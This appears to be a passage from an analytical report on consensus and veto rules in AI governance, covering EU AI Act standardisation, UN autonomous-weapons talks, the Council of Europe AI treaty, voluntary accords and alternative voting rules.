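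A draft can have unanimous support in a working group and still be rejected by national bodies for several reasons. The experts in the group speak for themselves, while a national body has to combine the views of many people who weren't there, including experts who first read the draft during the Enquiry. Some countries may have had nobody in the group. The experts may also have agreed that the draft was ready for comment without thinking it was ready for publication. And the new rules gave any country that wanted changes a reason to vote no. How much each of these mattered can't be determined from the published results, but the results show that "unanimous" covered far fewer people than a reader might assume.

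The project editor proposed an answer to each comment, and anyone who was dissatisfied could ask the group to reconsider. The group considered those requests at a five-day meeting in London in early March. People therefore had to raise an objection twice, which saves time on trivial points but also filters out those who don't have the time or confidence to insist.

The package allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the Formal Vote only after a positive Enquiry, so this draft needed a Formal Vote. A catalogue entry for the standard shows that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026 but gives no tally. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) confirms that the text passed in June and credits ANEC's experts with contributing from the beginning. The standard was available by the end of July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's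 *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the Commission's decision to cite the standard appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. This was exactly a year after the working group's unanimous agreement.

The second vote probably improved the text in some respects, since so many comments had been submitted, but only a comparison of the two full versions could show whether it became stricter or laxer. The scope statement in the Enquiry draft covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system, while the final description leaves out improvement. It also adds that the standard is mainly for providers of high-risk systems. Either edit could be a concession or just a clarification.

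### A risk standard without risk limits

The same working group wrote the risk-management draft, prEN 18228, under the same leadership and rules, but it took longer. In late 2025 the group was still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider the editor's answers, and was reviewing whom the standard should apply to. It finished the draft in December and sent it to the Commission for a check before the Enquiry. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed prEN 18228 as under development in July 2026.

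The quality-management draft may have reached its Enquiry first partly because of its subject. A quality-management standard can build on well-known models, and the Enquiry draft includes tables that match its clauses to two of them, ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. A risk-management standard raises harder questions about whose harm counts and how much is too much. The two drafts also faced different procedures. In November 2025, the Commission announced that it would formally assess every requested draft before the Enquiry stage. The quality-management draft had already gone to its Enquiry by then, but the risk-management draft had to pass the extra check.

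The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it sets no maximum acceptable level for any of them. It gives providers methods for deciding whether their safeguards reduce the risks to an acceptable level. A provider of a diagnostic system, for example, would have to identify the harm from missed cases, act to reduce it and justify the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the standard wouldn't set a maximum rate of missed cases.

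The AI Act is enough to explain why the standards set out a procedure rather than a numerical limit on risk. Article 9 requires a risk-management process and leaves the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", without giving a threshold. The Commission's request likewise asks for specifications for a risk-management system, and a general standard could hardly set one limit for every use. Consensus can also lead to this outcome, since a committee that can't agree on a number can usually agree on a procedure for choosing one.

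The Commission's quality criteria for standards can conflict. Under the checklist it uses to assess drafts, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting legal requirements. A firm rule for deciding when a risk is acceptable would leave less room for arbitrary choices, but it could easily involve interpreting the law.

The missing limits are poor evidence that anyone used a veto. No public document shows that a member proposed limits and others blocked them. The committee could still have done more within the law, for example by setting minimum conditions that any provider must meet before calling a risk acceptable. Confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone suggested this.

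There is better evidence that the committee dropped other material to save time. Experts had contributed to a catalogue of AI risks, but the group set it aside to finish the main standard sooner and planned to return to it in 2026. Luxembourg's data sheet lists what looks like the same project, a checklist of AI risks, as a future technical report. Such reports can't contain requirements. If the checklist is published in that form, a provider could ignore a risk on it and still comply with the standard, unless the main text also required the provider to consider that risk.

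### How much of the delay came from consensus

For the quality-management standard, the dates allow a rough answer. The period between the Commission's deadline and the closing of the final vote divides into three parts:

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April to 14 October 2025 | 5½ months | The working group completed the text after the deadline |
| 14 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | 3 months | The draft went through the Enquiry |
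| 22 January to 11 June 2026 | 4½ months | The committee handled the comments and the national bodies voted again |

Disagreement among the national bodies caused the third period. If the draft had passed its Enquiry, CEN could have published it without another vote, so losing the first vote delayed publication by up to four and a half months, about a third of the total. The second period was procedure that any European standard needs. The first is the hardest to interpret, because a group can be slow to agree on a text when its members want different things or when the text isn't good enough yet.

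Several causes of the delays other than disagreement are well documented. The drafters began before the law was final, and the request for standards that matched it came two years after the original. They couldn't simply adopt the existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission found that it uses a different concept of risk from the AI Act and serves a different purpose. At the Copenhagen meeting, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. According to ETUC's report of the same meeting, the draft on datasets still needed more contributions, which suggests that the main problem was not too many people arguing over the wording.

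Poor drafts also slowed the work. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure, scope, and how they fitted together. Later that year, the Commission found that the cybersecurity draft would not qualify for citation as it stood, and its drafters began a comprehensive rewrite.

However, a shortage of expertise in the committee is a convenient explanation for the Commission, which issued its request before the law existed and changed it two years later. Building agreement also seems to have taken a lot of work. One draft drew more than 400 requests for reconsideration, which must have taken up many meetings, even if most concerned unclear wording. ETUC doesn't report how many reflected real conflicts of interest.

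JTC 21 has produced too few texts for a comparison like Simcoe's, which separated conflict from difficulty as causes of delay at the IETF. The evidence indicates that consensus-building lengthened a delay that had already begun for other reasons. There is no public evidence that any participant stalled on purpose, although the confidentiality rules would make deliberate stalling difficult to detect.

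### What the Commission can do without a standard

The Commission has no vote in JTC 21 but has considerable influence over what the committee writes. Seven of its officials were registered as observers when it replied to the Ombudsman. They explain the law and warn of problems that would prevent citation. The drafters need that citation, so they have good reason to listen, as the cybersecurity rewrite shows. A consumer organisation can make the same comments, but it has no citation to withhold if the drafters ignore them.

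Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can also adopt its own "common specifications" if, for example, the harmonised standards are late, don't satisfy its request or give too little protection to fundamental rights. A company that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A company that doesn't follow the specifications must show that its own solution is at least as good.

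The Commission's fallback power to adopt common specifications gives a developer less reason to block a standard and a consumer group more reason to reject a weak one. But neither will act on it unless they expect the Commission to use that power, and it has given them little reason to. In its reply of February 2026, the Commission said it wasn't planning common specifications at that stage, although the standards were already late. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards it judged inadequate, so the threat was stronger against inadequate standards than against late ones.

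The Commission has sensible reasons to hesitate over writing specifications itself. Its officials would face the same technical questions as the committee with far fewer people, and companies might trust the result less. But guidance, unlike specifications, carries no presumption of conformity, so it is a weaker substitute for a standard.

The new dates also change companies' incentives to agree on standards. Until December 2027, a provider of hiring software has no high-risk duties under the Act, so the lack of a risk-management standard has little effect on it. After that date, a provider without a standard to follow would have to persuade the authorities that its own method of managing risks is good enough, so companies that were content to wait should then become more willing to agree. If the standard is still missing as the date approaches, the Commission can write specifications, issue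 guidance or ask legislators for another postponement. Companies that expect a postponement will have much less reason to compromise beforehand.

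## Agreements among states and companies on AI

A national standards body in Europe must publish even a standard it voted against, but a state can stay out of a treaty it dislikes, and a company can decline to sign a voluntary pledge. Other participants may therefore weaken a text to keep a reluctant one in, even if it has no vote. In the talks on autonomous weapons, the reluctant states also have a veto.

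### Stopping a conference before it starts

Lethal autonomous weapons systems select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The laws of war already apply to them, but no treaty deals with them specifically. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed them since 2014. The convention has separate protocols on particular weapons, so new rules could be added as another protocol.

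The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the president can't set a lone objection aside as the chair of an ISO/IEC committee can. The parties have not restricted a new type of weapon since they banned blinding lasers in 1995. (A protocol from 2003 deals with explosives left behind after a war.)

Procedural decisions need consensus too. When the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part. The objection blocked the agenda and halted the formal meeting before noon, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Conference president Julien Thoni, the Swiss ambassador, moved the discussion into closed informal talks. Russia's representative promised him "full, positive and constructive support".

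Russia had used the same method before. In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules of procedure without restrictions on observers, so the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their annual meeting informally, as Varella (2024) describes in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. In 2022 the disarmament campaigner Ray Acheson complained in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* that states were using consensus as a veto.

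A state that blocks the agenda can use up negotiating time without arguing against the treaty. The conference had five days, so each day spent on procedure left the treaty's supporters less time to press for it, but the delay did not hurt states that were content without a treaty.

Russia also got part of what it wanted, because the informal talks kept many observers out. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, later complained about this. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president over the exclusion of states that aren't parties, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article based on The Guardian's reporting. The dispute also prevented the conference from formally reviewing how states apply the convention, which is a large part of such a conference's purpose. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack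 of binding treaty* (2026) reports that this disappointed the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The mandate of the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons was ending, so the conference had to decide what would happen next. Government delegates in this group do the detailed work, and the parties renew its instructions every few years. In 2021 they told it to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" but left open the kind of instrument (United Nations, 2025). Both mandates required the group to work by consensus.

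The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair told the conference's preparatory committee, according to a United Nations transcript. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system and affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. It also includes restrictions on systems that can't comply.

Many delegations had wanted more, but states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons, to ethical considerations, or to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It covers only international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, whereas earlier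 text had covered all international law. According to РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений*, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and also removed a requirement that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike.

The other delegations accepted these losses in return for a text that Russia and the United States joined in adopting. Many saw it as good enough to start negotiations. By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). A year later, the number had risen to 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority.

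Before the Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The United States proposed a longer process without them. France sought support for an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, an article written before the final deal. Delegates reached that deal shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

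| | Seven states' proposal | United States' proposal | What the conference adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate a treaty | Develop an instrument | "Elaborate" an instrument, by consensus |
| Legal form | Binding | Not binding | Open, with a recommendation due in 2028 |
| Time | One year | Five years | Two years, 2027 and 2028 |

Thoni told reporters that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says it was replaced with "develop", while WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, quotes "elaborate". The difference probably comes from translation, since Yeni Şafak relied on a French-language broadcaster and the French verb *élaborer* can mean either.

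Replacing this verb had less effect than changing "shall" to "should" in a standard would. Experts who spend two years elaborating an instrument will do much of what negotiators do, but their governments haven't committed to concluding a treaty. The 2021 mandate also used "elaborate", so the verb shows no progress since then. But the task has become more definite over five years, from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" to an instrument.

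The two-year deadline looks like a compromise that favoured the seven states, since it is much closer to the one year they wanted than to five years. But they wanted a finished treaty by their deadline, and the expert group will produce a text and a recommendation on its legal form. The parties would then have to adopt a protocol by consensus, and each state would have to decide whether to join it. Any party can block the expert group's text, its recommendation or the protocol.

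### Why Russia let the mandate through

Without an agreement among the parties, the expert group's mandate would have expired. Russia allowed two more years of work on an instrument, even though a state that wants no new rules should have been content to let the mandate expire.

In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots pointed to Article 8 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which any party can propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority agree, which now takes 65, a negotiating conference open to every state must be held. Seventy parties had already said they were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. Supporters could also take the subject to the UN General Assembly or write a treaty outside the UN. A state with a veto in one forum therefore has a reason to keep the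 talks there, since it may expect a worse outcome elsewhere.

Russia's statements fit this explanation. When it voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, it said the text was meant to undermine what states had built under the convention, particularly the expert group.

The threat was weaker than it might seem from the number 70, though. A government may be willing to negotiate alongside Russia and the United States but not to call a conference over their objections. Even if a majority convened the conference under Article 8, the states attending would still have to agree on a protocol. Perhaps the final mandate was weak enough for Russia to tolerate, since it commits no state to a binding rule and Russia can object again in 2028.

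The Associated Press wrote that any deal under consensus is likely to rest on the "lowest common denominator". That is roughly right about legal form, since the parties promised nothing that the least willing state opposed. But if that state preferred to end the work, it didn't get its way either.

### Conflicting lists of opponents

Accounts of the conference agree that Russia and the United States resisted a binding treaty. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for a statement everyone could accept. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, also lists Israel among the opponents.

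Antena 3 gives a longer list of opponents of a new binding law: South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. The same article describes European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. Four of the six listed countries are NATO members, so the two descriptions conflict unless at least one is qualified.

One explanation is that the reports combine several questions. A government might want new rules but not binding ones, or a binding treaty but not a one-year deadline. France's proposal for a mixed instrument would count as support on one question and opposition on another.

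In October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, held a recorded vote and approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, but none of the six other countries on Antena 3's list did. This suggests that the five opposed the call for negotiations, while the six preferred a weaker agreement to a treaty. The vote doesn't show how each delegation argued in the closed sessions a month later.

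Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states at the conference that wanted a treaty, Reuters reported around 100, and The Guardian reported more than 100. The coalition's count of 130 is higher because it covers support expressed anywhere, including by countries outside the convention.

Opponents of new law on autonomous weapons argue that international humanitarian law is enough because it already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and avoid disproportionate harm. Supporters reply that an operator who doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where, will have trouble making those judgments. Anews reports a related warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

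The United States has also objected to international control of military AI more generally. In 2025 it voted against a separate UN resolution on military AI, which it had supported the year before. It argued that the text could lead to centralised global control over a critical technology and over American forces, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

### The same question in the General Assembly

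In the General Assembly, every UN member has one vote and no state has a veto. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the votes for and against, and some important questions need two-thirds. A disarmament resolution goes through the First Committee and then the full Assembly, so there are usually two votes a year on the same text. Each set of figures in this table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

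| Year | What the resolution asked for | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | Informal talks in New York in 2025 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | Completion of the expert group's elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument | 163–5–9 | Vote due after the committee stage |

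The 2023 committee figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and the 2024 figures come from the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) gives the General Assembly's votes for both years, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the 2025 vote.

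Small changes in the vote totals mean little because attendance varies. In 2023, support fell by 12 votes between the committee and the Assembly, but ten fewer states took part. In all four years, between 91% and 93% of the states taking part in the committee vote supported the resolutions, even as the request grew from a report to negotiations. It is therefore unlikely that many governments supported the early resolutions only because the requests were so modest.

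The 2026 vote also gives a minimum for how many parties to the weapons convention wanted negotiations. Of the UN's 193 members, 30 did not vote in favour. Two of the convention's 128 parties, the Holy See and Palestine, have no vote in the Assembly. Even if all 30 members were parties to the convention, about 96 parties must have voted yes. At least three-quarters of the parties therefore supported a call for negotiations in October, but in November the parties could not agree to use the word "negotiations".

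Few other cases allow such a direct comparison, because nearly the same question came up under two decision rules within weeks. The Geneva result differed from the majority's position on whether to start negotiating. The votes are weaker evidence of what the majority wants an instrument to contain. The 2026 resolution called only for "an instrument", so a government that wants a non-binding declaration could support it, and states that want a total ban on weapons that target people voted the same way as states that don't.

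The totals stayed stable, but the countries opposed changed. In 2023 the no votes in the committee came from Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. Israel and North Korea abstained that year and voted no in 2026. The United States neither opposed nor abstained in 2023, but by 2026 it was voting no. China abstained in both years. These changes barely show in a tally that counts every country equally, but they matter a lot for a treaty on weapons that only some countries are close to mastering.

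Governments also risk little by voting yes, because the resolutions aren't binding. A government can vote for negotiations and then resist every strict clause once they start, or refuse to join the treaty. A different voting rule wouldn't be enough to fix this, since a majority can adopt a text but can't make other states accept it. If an agreement can't be enforced and works only when every state takes part, as in Maggi and Morelli's model, it is worth getting the consent of unwilling states even on poor terms.

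The sponsors of the resolutions have acted as if they believe this. In 2024 they could have passed a mandate for treaty negotiations by majority vote. According to Human Rights Watch, they left it out because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed it. So powerful states would keep at least some of their influence in Geneva even if they lost their veto.

### A treaty weakened for states without a vote

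In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. States that ratify the treaty must make sure that the use of AI respects all three. The negotiators came from the member states, the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

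The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers can approve a convention without consensus, although people often describe such treaties as products of consensus. Each member has one vote, and approval requires two-thirds of the votes cast, provided that these come from a majority of all members. If all 46 vote, 31 votes are enough. The negotiators of the AI treaty sought general agreement, but no member state had a formal veto over its adoption, and the countries from outside the organisation had no vote.

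The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. Early drafts covered AI systems used by public bodies or companies. The United States wanted the obligations to apply to public authorities and to let each state decide whether to extend them to companies. Several other governments were sympathetic to this position. The European Commission and many civil society groups wanted companies covered in the same way as governments.

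Under Article 3 of the final text, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the convention's main obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

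Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan. If the country has chosen to apply the treaty's obligations to companies, the bank's customers should benefit from its rules on transparency, equality and remedies. If the country has chosen other measures, the government might rely on an existing consumer law or a voluntary code. It would still have to address the risks, but the treaty would give the customers much less protection.

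The states that wanted full coverage therefore gave up a common set of duties for companies everywhere, but they avoided a complete exemption and gained a public declaration that others can criticise. They also kept the freedom to regulate their own companies as strictly as they like. As further concessions, the text excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

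The United States had no vote, but it had influence because the others wanted a treaty it might join. They could have adopted a stricter one without it, but that treaty would have left out the country where most of the leading AI companies are based, so they preferred a weaker text.

The states that accepted the flexible clause on companies got something less secure in return. The United States signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened for signature, but it isn't bound until it ratifies, and a later government can decide not to. The clause stays in the treaty for everyone whether or not the United States ratifies.

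No single state can block the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. It binds only the states that ratify it, so a country can avoid the duties by staying out but cannot stop others from accepting them.

### Declarations open to signature

International AI summits usually end with a declaration that governments can choose to sign. It creates no legal duties, and a government that refuses to sign can't stop the others from publishing it.

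At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the EU, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. In a speech at the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. Under a strict consensus rule, either country could have blocked the statement.

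Open signature doesn't remove the pressure to weaken a text, because the host usually wants many signatories. The committee of five illustrates the choice between a stronger text and a longer list of signatories. Its members prefer testing requirements of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and if the fallback is 0, each will accept any requirement up to twice its preferred level.

| Strictness of the text | Members willing to sign |
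|---|---|
| 40 | 5 |
| 80 | 4 |
| 100 | 3 |

The host could publish a text at 80 and lose one member, or a text at 100 and lose two. If each country's tests mainly protect its own people, four countries at 80 may achieve more than five at 40. But if the country that refuses builds the most dangerous systems, losing it may outweigh the others' gains.

The declaration from the India summit of February 2026 attracted wider support than the Paris statement of 2025, with the organisers counting 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. It dealt largely with access to AI, economic development and voluntary cooperation, so the wider support isn't evidence that governments had agreed to stricter safety rules. The United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign the Paris statement. Softer wording may have won them over, but they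 may also have signed because the subjects were different or to please the host.

A refusal to sign is public, unlike many objections to a consensus text. Anyone could see which governments had not signed the Paris statement and ask them why. But the list of signatories doesn't show any concessions made to those who did sign.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

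Each of the six companies can set up internal controls, hire an auditor and create a board committee without a joint decision. Each company decided only on its own participation. If Meta, for example, had refused to sign, the other five could still have appointed their auditors. In that respect the accord resembles the Paris statement more than the weapons convention.

A company may still have influenced what the others signed. If the White House wanted all the leading developers to take part, any one of them could have asked for weaker terms as a condition of joining, much as the United States did with the Council of Europe's treaty. We can't tell from a list of signatories whether this happened.

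Companies would gain a veto over each other, even without a written unanimity rule, if each made its promise conditional on all the others complying. Suppose six companies are each willing to delay a risky release for extra testing, but only if the other five do the same, because each fears losing customers to a rival that doesn't wait. If one company refuses, the others are no longer committed to delaying.

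A weaker condition makes the arrangement harder to block. If each company needs only four of the others to take part, five can continue after one refuses, since each of the five still has four partners. If a second company refuses, the remaining four have only three partners each, and they all stop. With *n* companies that each require *k* others, it takes *n* − *k* refusals to end the arrangement:

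| Other companies each one requires, out of five | Refusals that end the arrangement |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 6 |

The last row describes unconditional promises, which end only if every company abandons its own. The measures reported in the accord look closest to this, because a firm benefits from good internal controls even if its competitors have none. Delaying a product is different, because it hurts the company that waits and lets rivals take its customers. A voluntary accord is therefore more likely to hold for audits than for delays, unless the companies can check on each other and are willing to continue if one or two drop out.

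## Decision rules that limit a single veto

An organisation that doesn't want one member to hold up all the others has options besides consensus and plain majority voting, and they differ in who can block a decision. It can give members a way to vote no without blocking, take the veto away from a lone objector, require opponents to object in writing, or let the willing members go ahead without the rest.

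### A no vote that isn't a veto

Under a unanimity rule, a member with a mild doubt must either approve the text or block it. Majority rule with a veto lets each member approve, vote no or veto. The text passes if nobody vetoes it and more members approve than vote no. An abstention can replace the no vote, as long as approvals must still outnumber abstentions.

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can decline to support a resolution without blocking it. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, and by long practice an abstention isn't a veto. In March 2011 Russia and China had reservations about authorising force to protect civilians in Libya, but they abstained, and the resolution passed with ten votes in favour and five abstentions. The ten elected members have no veto, though any seven members of the Council can stop a resolution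 by withholding their votes.

In *Get rid of unanimity rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) argue that majority rule with a veto is better than the usual unanimity rules when members have different information. In the jury model, members whose own information favors rejection often vote to approve, because a single no would block the proposal. If they can vote no without vetoing, they can report what they found and let the majority decide. In the model's committee of five, if nobody vetoes, this cuts the rates of wrong approvals and wrong rejections to 6% each, the same as under majority rule.

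The veto is still useful when one member's evidence outweighs everyone else's. Suppose four members gave a medical AI system a quick check and found no problems, while the fifth has a log of it recommending a fatal dose. The four might outvote her under majority rule, but a veto lets her block the draft standard.

The rule works only if members save the veto for such cases. The model also has an equilibrium in which doubters veto whenever they would have blocked under unanimity. If everyone else either approves or vetoes, a single no vote never changes the result, so nobody gains by being the first to vote no. The committee then makes the same mistakes as under unanimity.

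The three economists tested the rule in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016). They ran 48 sessions at the University of Bonn, each with 18 participants split into groups of nine. As in the earlier jar experiments, each participant saw one ball from the group's jar, and the group voted without talking on whether the jar was red or blue. Everyone in a group earned 100 points if the group named the right jar and 10 if it didn't. Red was the default, so a single veto made the group choose red. Each session had 50 rounds, and the results below come from the last 25.

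In half the sessions, each ball matched the jar's colour 70% of the time, so red and blue balls were equally strong evidence. In the other half, the blue jar was 99% blue and the red jar only 30% red. A red ball was then 30 times as likely to come from the red jar, while eight blue balls together favoured the blue jar by about 16 to 1. One red ball should therefore have been enough to choose the red jar, even against eight blue ones.

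| Rule | Mistakes, equally strong evidence | Model's prediction | Mistakes, red much stronger | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 12.3% | 9.9% | 29.3% | 24.2% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 34.0% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 9.9% | 13.3% | 6.3% |
| Majority with a veto, relabelled | 36.3% | 9.9% | 15.7% | 6.3% |

Majority rule failed when one member could hold decisive evidence, and unanimity failed when nobody did. Majority rule with a veto did well in both cases. It did slightly worse than unanimity in the second case, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

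The last row is the most useful for designing a ballot. The experimenters kept the rule the same but renamed the choices from "blue", "red" and "veto blue" to "blue", "abstain" and "red", so that "red" was now the veto. Many people who saw a red ball picked "red". With equally strong evidence, they vetoed 27.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% under the first labels, and even people who saw a blue ball vetoed more often (5% instead of 0.5%). If all nine members of a group vetoed at these average rates and the right answer was blue, the chance of at least one veto would rise from about 9% to 68%. A committee that adopts this rule should therefore make the ordinary no vote the obvious choice for someone with a doubt, and give the veto a name that people won't pick by accident.

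As in other experiments of this kind, the ban on talking probably makes the voting rule look more important than it would be in a committee that has discussed a text for months.

The participants also all wanted the same outcome. When members know what they want and disagree, the extra no vote makes no difference. In the committee that has to choose how strictly developers must test AI systems, the member who prefers 20 will veto anything above 40 under either rule. Bouton and colleagues note that adding members with private reasons to keep the status quo doesn't change how the two rules compare, assuming that everyone votes strategically. But it does make vetoes harder to interpret. A veto is a sign of strong evidence against the draft when everyone wants a sound test, but a member that would lose sales may veto for that reason alone, and the others may be unable to tell.

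Majority rule with a veto protects a committee from members who block a text because they have no milder way to express a doubt, but not from members who block deliberately. To overcome a deliberate block, the other members need a way to proceed over an objection.

### Voting as a last resort

Governments spent most of the 1970s negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers matters such as fishing, shipping lanes and seabed mining. They agreed not to vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted all efforts to reach general agreement. After that, a text needed the support of two-thirds of the states present and voting, and those in favour also had to be a majority of all the states taking part. Any 15 delegations could make the president delay the first vote on a question for up to ten days to allow more negotiation.

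In April 1982 the United States, which objected to the rules on seabed mining, asked for a vote on the whole convention and lost by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. Of the 134 states that voted for or against, 45 would have had to vote no to block the text. Under this rule, about a third of the voters could block a text, but no single state could, not even the most powerful one. The United States could still refuse to join, and it has not joined since, although governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994 largely to meet the objections of industrialised countries.

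The rule depends on someone deciding when negotiators have exhausted their efforts to reach consensus. A majority that already has the votes may want to end the talks early, while its opponents can always ask for another round. The talks become a formality if the chair calls the vote too soon, but if the chair never calls it, the members are back under ordinary consensus, as at the WTO.

### Consensus minus one

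A milder change is to let a group act when everyone but one member agrees. In a body of 30, it then takes two objections to block a text.

The best-known rule of this kind removes the veto only from a state accused of wrongdoing. In January 1992 the members of the security body now called the OSCE agreed that they could act without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They could take only political steps, and only outside that state's territory. In July 1992 they used the rule to suspend Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia.

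Under this rule, a state loses its veto only when it is the accused, so a single ally can still block action against it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the other members could have acted against Russia without its consent, but they still needed the consent of Belarus, which had let Russian troops invade from its territory.

A general rule of consensus minus one would let members override any lone objector. At the WTO conference in March 2026, it would have allowed the other 165 members to adopt the investment agreement over India's objection. Shortly before the conference, Turkey was still objecting too, and the rule wouldn't have let members override both. When two members object under this rule, supporters need to win over only one of them, so each objector has a reason to keep the other from giving in.

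A rule that lets a group override a lone objector rests on the assumption that the objector is unreasonable, which may be wrong. If one country has most of the leading AI companies, it may be alone in opposing a standard because nearly all the costs fall on it. In a standards committee, the overridden member might be the only one who speaks for patients.

### Letting silence count as acceptance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, limits vetoes by requiring governments to act if they want to stop an amendment. Under its 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member governments had formally accepted it. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever received enough acceptances. Some governments may have disliked the amendments, but others probably just never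 finished the paperwork.

The 1974 version of the convention, known as SOLAS, introduced *tacit acceptance* for most of its technical rules. A committee adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority of the governments present and voting. Governments then normally have two years to object, though the committee can set a different period of at least one year. According to the treaty text on i-law, a legal database, the amendment is stopped if more than one-third of the governments object in that time, or if the governments that object together have at least half of the world's merchant fleet by gross tonnage.

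With 30 governments, the old rule required 20 to accept an amendment, so 11 could block it by doing nothing. Under the new rule, blocking an amendment still takes 11 governments, but each must object in writing.

| Rule, for 30 members | Opponents needed to block | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1 | Withhold approval |
| Consensus minus one | 2 | Object |
| Two-thirds vote, with everyone voting | 11 | Vote no |
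| Two-thirds must formally accept | 11 | Nothing |
| Tacit acceptance, one-third test | 11 | Object before the deadline |

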